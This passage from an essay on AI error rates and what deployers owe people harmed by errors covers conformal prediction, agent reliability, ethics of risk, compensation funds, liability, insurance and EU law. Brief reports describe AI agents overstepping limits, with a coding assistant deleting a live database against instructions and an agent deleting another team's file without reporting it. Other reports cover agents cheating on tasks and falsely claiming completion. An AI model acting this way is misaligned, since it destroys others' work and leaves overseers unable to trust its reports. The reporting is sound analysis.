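Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the guarantee holds whatever model the developer starts with. A poor model just produces wide ranges. But the guarantee can fail if the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient.

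The guaranteed rate is also an average over the possible choices of held-out patients, and an unlucky choice gives a lower rate. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for how much lower. With 99 held-out patients, the developer can be 95% sure only that the true rate is at least about 85%. With 1,000, she can be 95% sure that it is at least about 88%.

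### Why the guarantee stops at the average

The hospital's promise is a marginal guarantee, because it holds on average over all patients. Each patient would prefer a conditional one, which holds for people with exactly her characteristics, x:

P(Y in C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

The two can be far apart. Suppose a system gives ranges to 10,000 people.

| | People | Range contains the true answer | Range misses it |
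|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths of people | 9,000 | 8,820 (98%) | 180 |
| The remaining tenth | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 820 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 |

The developer has kept her 90% promise, although the ranges are nearly useless for 1,000 people. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Vovk imagines a system that is wrong about 10% of men and no women, and notes that both groups could be unhappy to hear its error rate described as 5%.

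Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise the conditional version for every possible kind of data. If nobody in the records exactly matches a 43-year-old woman's age, income and medical history, a method that assumes nothing about the data cannot rule out that people exactly like her have quite different outcomes from people nearly like her. It therefore has to give her a range wide enough to include almost anything. Vovk showed that a 90% guarantee requires an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, each answer must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set must contain both answers at least 80% of the time.

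Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 95% success in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A developer can achieve this crudely by giving everyone a 99.5% range, because even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fell within a single group that makes up a tenth of it, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. But these ranges are much wider than 95% ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

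A developer with enough data can come close to the conditional guarantee if similar people have similar outcomes. That assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure, but it was wrong for the Northern Ireland families whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped, because their travel records looked just like those of people who had left the country for good. A complainant can fairly ask what the deployer assumed about people like her and whether anyone checked.

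### Guarantees for named groups

The impossibility result still stands, but *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several ways to get round part of it. The simplest is to choose some groups in advance and calculate a separate threshold for each. In the example above, the remaining tenth would get much wider ranges, which would be right 90% of the time. Each group needs at least nine held-out people for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the largest error in the group.

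A method proposed by Barber and colleagues gives a person who belongs to several groups the widest of those groups' ranges. This partly answers the reference class problem. The claimant with irregular earnings and thirty years at one address would get the wider of her two ranges, and nobody would have to decide which group she really belonged to. But the developer has to name the groups first and may miss some, as HMRC did with people who fly home through Dublin. If the developer names too many groups for the available data, the ranges become as wide as the crude method's.

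Deployers also need to choose the right group for a guarantee. Developers can guarantee a success rate separately for each true answer, such as 95% for eligible claimants and 95% for ineligible ones. The imaginary benefits system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity does this, yet 72% of the people it flags are eligible. A flagged claimant needs a guarantee about the success rate among flagged people.

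A guarantee about a prediction may also not extend to the decision based on it. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes the deployer's actions do not affect the true answer. If an insurer stops paying for care on day 17, the predicted discharge date, the patient may go home that day because she cannot afford to stay, and the records will show that the prediction was right. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between these guarantees and what decision makers want "murky".

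### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A deployer can also let the system decide only cases where its confidence is high, and send the rest to staff. Suppose a system would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it decided them all.

| | Cases | Errors if the system decides | Errors if staff decide the doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 700 | 14 | 14 |
| Low confidence | 300 | 86 | 30 |
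| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 44 |

Staff get a tenth of the doubtful cases wrong, since those cases are hard for people too. At $20 a review, the deployer spends $6,000 to prevent 56 errors. It should refer a case if

(system's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × loss from an error > cost of review.

If an error costs someone $500, the break-even rule is to refer to a human reviewer any case in which the system has more than a 14% chance of being wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) works out break-even points of this kind, counting both the cost of review and the reviewer's mistakes. The formula depends on calibration, because a badly overconfident system will keep cases it should refer.

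The deployer chooses the threshold, so it is responsible for the threshold's effects. Breast screening programmes use AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44.2% in the MASAI trial and by 62.6% in a Danish simulation, and that the operator chooses how large the saving is. The share of women called back for further tests fell by 20% in Denmark and rose by 13% in Spain. The review attributes such differences to the threshold and to how staff settle disagreements, not to the algorithm.

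Referral does not help the 14 people whom the system got wrong with high confidence, because nobody reviewed their cases. The error rate among the cases the system kept is only 2%, but that is also an average.

### Confidence in language models

Language models can state a confidence in words or numbers, which deployers could use to decide what to refer. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability that each answer was right. Some questions were unanswerable in practice, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

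(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Somebody who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as someone who claims to be certain of every answer and gets about 37% wrong. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so deployers cannot assume that a recent model's confidence is reliable.

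Developers can improve a model's calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut the rate of confident errors more than tenfold without making the model less accurate, and most of the remaining errors came with low confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports calibration four to seven times better after researchers read a model's internal signals of accuracy and adjusted its stated confidence to match. A deployer still has to test calibration on its own cases, because a model that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on benefit claims.

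### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An AI agent carries out a task by itself over several steps, such as finding a booking, checking the rules and issuing a refund. Developers usually report the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this average leaves out four other things:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
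- robustness, or whether it copes with rephrased requests and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail;
- severity, or how much harm its failures do.

They describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. To measure consistency, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the scores over tasks. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of completing each task scores 0.04. Both have 60% accuracy, but only the first agent's deployer can identify which tasks not to give it. A customer refused by the second agent can complain that someone with an identical request got a refund, and the accuracy rate doesn't justify treating them differently.

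An agent's average pass rate can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 computer tasks twice and passed 52.5% both times. But 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. The agent failed about 24 tasks it had passed before and passed about 24 it had failed.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, 20 times each.

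| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks 20 times in a row. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done so for almost none, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's failures were much more scattered, which makes it harder to use safely than the nine-point gap in average success suggests. Claude Opus 5 also averaged 81% on retail tasks and 50% on travel bookings, so a hotel should not rely on the overall figure.

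Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success falls in roughly this way, and that the risk of failure at each step rises as the task goes on. It recommends reporting success by task length rather than as a single figure.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably, and agents coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. One of the two tests had only 26 usable customer-service tasks, and newer models may do better, so the results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge but weaker evidence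 that they always will.

The researchers deliberately left severity out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A deployer needs many tests to show that such failures are rare. Even 300 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, gives figures for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. This is partly because a 99% figure would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort it.

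A deployer also cannot rely on an agent's own report that it has finished. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes that a benchmark had recorded. They checked whether the benchmark's own rules supported the pass, whether the agent had really computed its answer, whether its claims about the work were true, and whether the result held up when the agent repeated the task. Only 19 passes met all four conditions.

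### Outputs that a checker can test

Some outputs need no accuracy rate, because a user can check each one. The program Lean, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. If Lean accepts a proof, it does not matter whether the AI that wrote it succeeds 99% of the time or 1%. Failed attempts take time, but Lean rejects them, so nobody mistakes them for valid proofs.

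Developers can check software in the same way if they first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs for 43 software projects and prove that they met their specifications. The best agent fully succeeded on 27. A 63% success rate would be alarming in a system that issued refunds, but here the user knows which 27 are correct. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) built tools for proving similar things about existing programs.

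A proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. One of Ye and colleagues' examples requires a new bank account to start with a balance of zero. That rule alone would allow a program that opened the account correctly and emptied every other account. A full specification would forbid this, but someone has to think to include it. Ye and colleagues reviewed their specifications by hand and still missed several errors, which were discovered when they let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong.

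Most decisions that people complain about have no such checker. A developer could have proved that Robodebt's software averaged each person's income exactly as the government specified, but the debts would still have been unlawful. No program can verify that a claimant is too ill to work or that a shadow on a scan is harmless. A checker can confirm the arithmetic in every award, but someone still has to ask the claimant whether the earnings on her file are hers.

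## What is owed to people harmed by a system that is better on average?

A deployer that replaces an old method with a better one will still make mistakes, and some of them will harm people whom the old method would have served well. Selbst gives the example of a hospital that gets 10% of its cancer screenings wrong, then brings in AI and gets 5% wrong. Because machines make different mistakes from people, Selbst expects the new errors to fall on an "almost entirely different set of people", who will have no legal remedy.

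Suppose the hospital screens 1,000 patients, and the AI is no more likely to be wrong about patients a radiologist would have misjudged than about other patients.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The switch spares 95 patients an error, harms 45 whom a radiologist would have diagnosed correctly, and makes no difference to five who would have suffered an error either way. The number of newly harmed patients would be zero if the AI misread only scans that radiologists also misread, and 50 if it never misread the same ones. The true number is probably in between, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect.

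A patient can sometimes find out whether she is one of the 45. The hospital can mix her old scan with ordinary ones and give them to several radiologists who do not know what happened to her. If nearly all of them catch the tumour, she probably missed an early diagnosis because of the switch. The hospital could tell her that the switch halved her own chance of an error. That is a better reply than saying it spared 95 other people, because she may reasonably ask what that has to do with her.

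### The argument from lower risk

Philosophers call this an ex ante justification, because it judges a decision by the risks people faced beforehand. An ex post justification considers what then happens to them. The ex ante argument for the hospital has five steps:

1. The switch cut each patient's risk of an error from 10% to 5%.
2. Nobody could know in advance whom the errors would affect.
3. So each patient had good reason to accept the switch.
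4. A policy that everyone had good reason to accept beforehand wrongs nobody.
5. So the hospital did not wrong the 45.

The philosopher Johann Frick defended reasoning of this kind in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualism is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and many small objections cannot together outweigh one large one. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) gives the example of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong. Likewise, a contractualist cannot justify the switch to the 45 merely by pointing out that the 95 outnumber them, and has to find a reason that holds for each patient.

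Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A parent choosing for one child could reasonably pick the second vaccine, and doctors who give it to all the children make that choice a million times. Frick concludes that if they can justify it to each child, they can justify the whole programme, even though they expect about 1,000 children to die. The hospital's choice is easier, because its patients face the same kind of harm at half the risk.

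### When the argument fails

An average can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have dense tissue, which the AI reads badly.

| | Patients | Radiologists' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 100 | 10 | 23 |
| Other patients | 900 | 90 | 27 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The overall error rate has still halved, but patients with dense tissue now face a 23% risk instead of 10%. The first step of the argument is false for them. Their risk rises by 13 percentage points while everyone else's falls by seven, so they have the strongest individual objection, and a contractualist who follows Frick should oppose the switch. The hospital can easily avoid this by leaving dense scans to radiologists. It would then make 37 errors in total, fewer than if it used the AI for everyone.

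The second step fails if the deployer could have known whom its errors would affect. If doctors had a list of the children for whom the vaccine would fail, those children would have no reason to accept it, and refusing to read the list would not change that. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should shrink only if the risk was a matter of objective chance, not merely because nobody knew who would suffer. This is a problem for software, which often gives the same answer each time it reads the same scan. When the hospital bought the AI, chance did play a part, because most of the tumours it would miss did not yet exist. But once a patient has had her scan, the 5% mostly reflects the hospital's ignorance rather than chance.

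Taken strictly, this would give almost every victim of a software error a full complaint. A more practical rule would depend on what the deployer could have found out with reasonable effort. HMRC could have worked out that people who fly home through Dublin would look like emigrants, so it cannot tell a family in Belfast that their risk was low.

The third step does not establish that anyone asked the patients. A patient can have good reason to accept the AI without having accepted it, and one who would have accepted it might also have wanted a second reading. Hospitals can justify emergency treatment of an unconscious patient by what she would have wanted, but a patient who comes for screening can be asked. Asking her would also show whether the hospital had misjudged what matters to her.

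The fourth step is too broad even if everyone's risk falls. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagined a society that kills healthy people chosen by lot and uses each one's organs to save several others. Everyone's chance of an early death falls, yet most people think the society wrongs those it kills. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. The hospital can fairly answer that it does not harm the 45 in order to save the 95, but then its defense depends on that answer as well as on the lower risk.

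### Judging by what happens

Scanlon's original theory took the ex post view. If the deployer can expect that somebody will suffer a severe injury, that person's objection counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. This seems to forbid far too much, including holiday flights, because aircraft occasionally drop parts on people below and no passenger's interest in a holiday outweighs a severe injury. Fried (2015, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*) argues that applying contractualist limits of this kind to ordinary risky conduct would rule out all action.

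The hospital does not face that difficulty. Somebody will suffer a missed cancer whichever system it uses, so the strongest objection to each is equally serious. Scanlon allows numbers to break such a tie, and 95 is more than 45. The two views therefore agree that the hospital may switch if the risk is evenly spread. They differ about what a patient who loses by the switch can object to, which is only a 5% risk (an improvement) on the ex ante view, but a missed cancer on the ex post view. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a middle position that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

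### The right decision can still leave a debt

A deployer that has won this argument may still owe the 45 something, because people sometimes have to pay for harm they were right to cause.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a steamship that was unloading in Duluth when a storm blew up. The wind reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The judges agreed that casting off would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship. They still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". They compared the case to that of a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

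Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that if the crew had taken due care, the damage was an inevitable accident, and that anyone who lets ships use a dock accepts that risk. Deployers make much the same argument. The majority would have agreed with him if the storm had blown a disabled ship into the dock. The case is weak authority for patients suing a hospital, because the hospital does not choose to put one patient's health at risk to save its own property. But a hospital that also cuts its costs by using AI is closer to the shipowner's position.

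Endörfer makes a similar point about Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Paying each victim $500,000 would cost $5 million. Paying all ten million people 50 cents in advance would cost the same, and someone who takes the ex ante view, considering only the expected value beforehand, has no reason to prefer either. Yet it would be callous to remind Jeb of his 50 cents and send him home, and Endörfer thinks the ex ante view cannot explain why.

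Defenders of the ex ante view can say that we should help Jeb anyway, as we would help anyone who had lost an arm. Endörfer replies that ordinary aid would get him to a hospital but would not replace his earnings. If aid were generous enough to do that, the ex post view would allow flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

A screening patient has a weaker claim than Jeb because she benefited from the switch. The hospital can say that it compensated her in advance by halving her risk, which was worth far more than 50 cents. This fairly answers a complaint that the switch treated her as expendable. It is a less good reason for making her bear the whole loss, because she had even better reason to accept a scheme that halved her risk and also paid her if she was harmed.

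### The vaccine fund

The United States has run such a scheme for vaccines since the late 1980s. Vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause, but a few people have serious reactions even when everyone has taken care. After a wave of lawsuits, some manufacturers left the market and others raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that people file petitions against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and court officers called special masters decide them.

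A petitioner does not have to show negligence. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon symptoms must start, and if her injury fits, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she has to prove the cause. The programme usually pays her lawyer even if she loses, and if it turns her down she may still be able to sue. A tax on every dose funds the programme, so the people who benefit from vaccination share the cost of the injuries. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

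By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the US vaccine injury compensation programme, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs it. The programme had found 13,310 of them eligible for payment, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion. Of the people who filed between 2006 and 2024, 11,050 received compensation. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in that period, so about two people were compensated per million doses. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

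The vaccine injury table is a good model for errors that are rare, serious and easy to recognise. A table for screening software might list an all-clear followed within a year by the discovery of a large tumour. A table for bad chatbot advice would be much harder to write. Vaccine cases also take two to three years on average, partly because the law allows only eight special masters to decide them.

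The main objection to a fund is that it weakens the manufacturer's reason to improve. The vaccine tax does not rise if a company's product injures more people. An AI fund could charge developers more when their systems make more errors, but that would give them a reason to hide errors.

A deployer could also point to a compensation fund that offers its victims very little. For example, a separate federal programme covers vaccines and drugs used in emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines. It has no judges, does not pay lawyers and requires stronger proof. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Most people who use it also lose the right to sue manufacturers.

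### Making the deployer pay

Strict liability would make the hospital or the developer pay for every harmful error. Selbst suggests it as one possible answer, along with broad insurance and regulation before harm occurs. He doubts that ordinary product liability would be enough, because if a court finds an AI defective for erring too often, nobody can tell which errors the defect caused. Suppose that a 5% error rate is acceptable and the system's is 8%. Of 80 errors in 1,000 cases, 30 are excessive, but there may be no way to tell which patients those 30 harmed. Strict liability would avoid this problem by compensating all 80.

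The main objection is that strict liability could deter hospitals from adopting safer systems. Suppose 20 of the radiologists' 100 errors are negligent, each error does $100,000 of harm, and every patient with a claim brings one.

| | Errors | Hospital pays if liable only for negligence | Hospital pays if liable for every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 100 | $2 million | $10 million |
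| AI | 50 | Little or nothing | $5 million |

If the law applies negligence to radiologists and strict liability to AI, the hospital pays $2 million if it keeps the radiologists and $5 million if it switches to AI. It may well keep them, in which case 50 more patients will suffer errors. If the hospital owes nothing for AI errors, it will switch, but it may also switch to a cheaper, worse AI. Applying strict liability to both would favour the safer system and give the hospital a reason to keep improving it, but it would be a radical change to medical law.

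New Zealand avoids part of this problem because its Accident Compensation Corporation covers many injuries from medical treatment, whether or not anyone was careless. A patient's cover therefore need not depend on whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The public bears most of the cost, which protects hospitals from large bills but gives them less reason to prevent errors.

### Insurance for AI errors

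Insurance could spread the cost of errors without a new public fund. But liability insurance, such as the malpractice cover Doctronic bought, normally pays only if the deployer is legally liable, so the 45 would get nothing from it unless the law or a contract entitled them to payment.

Some AI insurance policies have been narrower still. In May 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools harm customers. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), which reprints a Financial Times article, explains that one mistake alone would not trigger a payment. The AI had to perform worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by falling from 95% accuracy to 85%.

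A company with that policy would have no cover for the errors it makes in a normal year. This makes sense for the insurer, because expected errors are a running cost and not a risk, but it means the company has to pay customers for the ordinary 5% itself. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but the customer was entitled to the discount either way.

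Specialist cover has since grown. In January 2026 Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and advertised broader cover for generative AI and autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). The next month it launched a joint product with the insurer Chaucer, with preset rules for dividing a loss between cyber and AI policies (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*).

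Ordinary business insurers, by contrast, have been moving to exclude AI losses. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that a business may find that no single policy covers it fully. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were still spreading in November and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

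CSIS worries that many companies will treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden, which could deter safer systems as effectively as heavy liability would. Insurers reasonably fear that a single fault in an AI model used by thousands of businesses could lead them all to claim at once, whereas radiologists' mistakes happen one at a time. CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to cover the largest losses of this kind, as it does for nuclear accidents. That might persuade insurers to return, but they would still need to know how often AI systems fail, so CSIS also suggests a national database of AI incidents.

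## What should deployers of advanced AI owe in each case?

Testers now publish some of the failure figures that insurers need. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security start-up maintains, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In early December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs. A company that ran a million such tasks at that rate would have 8,000 cases of cheating. In general,

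expected errors = error rate × number of decisions,

so a better rate does not necessarily mean fewer victims. If the company's next agent cheats half as often but runs three million tasks, the number of cases rises to 12,000.

The 0.8% is also an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score, but a company that used it only for that one kind of work would see it cheat 200,000 times in a million runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. In a real company, that team would want the file back, or at least a warning, and the agent's average would be of little use to them.

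### One user among 800 million

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI had just updated its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In OpenAI's tests, the share of suicide-related responses that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

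OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably better than 91%, though we can't tell from the tests by how much. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people gives 108,000 ChatGPT failures a week, which is probably too high.

The 91% is also a rate per response, and somebody in a crisis may exchange hundreds of messages, so a small risk in each response adds up, as it does for an agent on a long task. Failures are probably also concentrated in a few conversations, which is worse for the people having them. OpenAI has said it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

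Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and wrongful death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that they also argue ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company never stepped in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

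OpenAI cannot use the 91% to show that it took care with Adam, because that figure comes from a model released after he died. Even if his model had scored 91%, the figure would mainly have been evidence that releasing it was reasonable, like OpenAI's general efforts to reduce false statements in the *Walters* case. It would be little help in deciding what the company should have done once its software had flagged Adam. The 100 good replies are a weak defence for the same reason, and the court will want to know about the others.

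The rate matters more to the product claim. California courts can weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and once the family has shown that the design helped cause the death, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A low failure rate across all users would help it do that. But OpenAI has reported that its October update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, which suggests that a safer design was possible. California bars the use of later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims.

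OpenAI therefore has good reason for its argument that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. No court had settled that question for these cases by the start of December 2026. In February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped 12 lawsuits together, including the Raines' despite their objection, and put the cases on hold until they had a trial judge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

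### Notice, reasons and records

Few people harmed by an error will fight a case like the Raines', but a deployer can offer them notice, reasons, a record of the decision, a chance to contest it, human review, a check before anything irreversible happens, correction of similar cases, and payment. These differ greatly in cost, and some work much better than others.

Notice is the easiest of these duties to meet, and the others depend on it. Michigan's fraud system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, so the chance to reply was of little use to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. Article 26 requires a deployer to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November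 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these, to December 2027 at the latest.

People who know the reasons for a decision can find mistakes in it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives someone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an accuracy rate explains neither. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and under the federal rules, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

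Giving reasons is harder for complex models, because an explanation written afterwards may not describe what the model really did. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in 2025, after a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough.

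A record of the decision costs little to store, but it protects a complainant only if she can get it. The subpostmasters could not read the error logs because Fujitsu held them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for benefits decisions, because Robodebt letters asked people about earnings from years before. Longer storage threatens privacy, especially in face recognition, where the police delete the images of people who do not match. But an agency that has stopped someone's payments already has a file on her, and it should keep the system's inputs, output and version for as long as she can challenge the decision.

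### A chance to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. None of the exceptions depends on accuracy, so under Article 22 a lender whose software is right 99.9% of the time owes the same as one whose software is right 80% of the time.

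The rule's weak point is the word "solely", because an organisation can try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 Britain instead relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records, but kept people's rights to be told about a decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene.

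A deployer that makes few mistakes can handle challenges to its decisions with little effort. Challenging a decision takes more time and worry for the complainant, and many people never try. Patients contested fewer than one in eight of the Medicare Advantage refusals that KFF counted, although most of those who did so won. A deployer can give people a more realistic chance of getting an error corrected by giving specific reasons, allowing enough time, continuing payments in the meantime and sending the complaint to someone with the power to change the result.

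### When human review helps

Lawmakers trust human review more than the evidence supports. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

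Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias badly. The bias occurs in the deployer's office, and its causes include how an organisation is run as well as how software looks, but only the provider has to help reviewers stay aware of it. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows.

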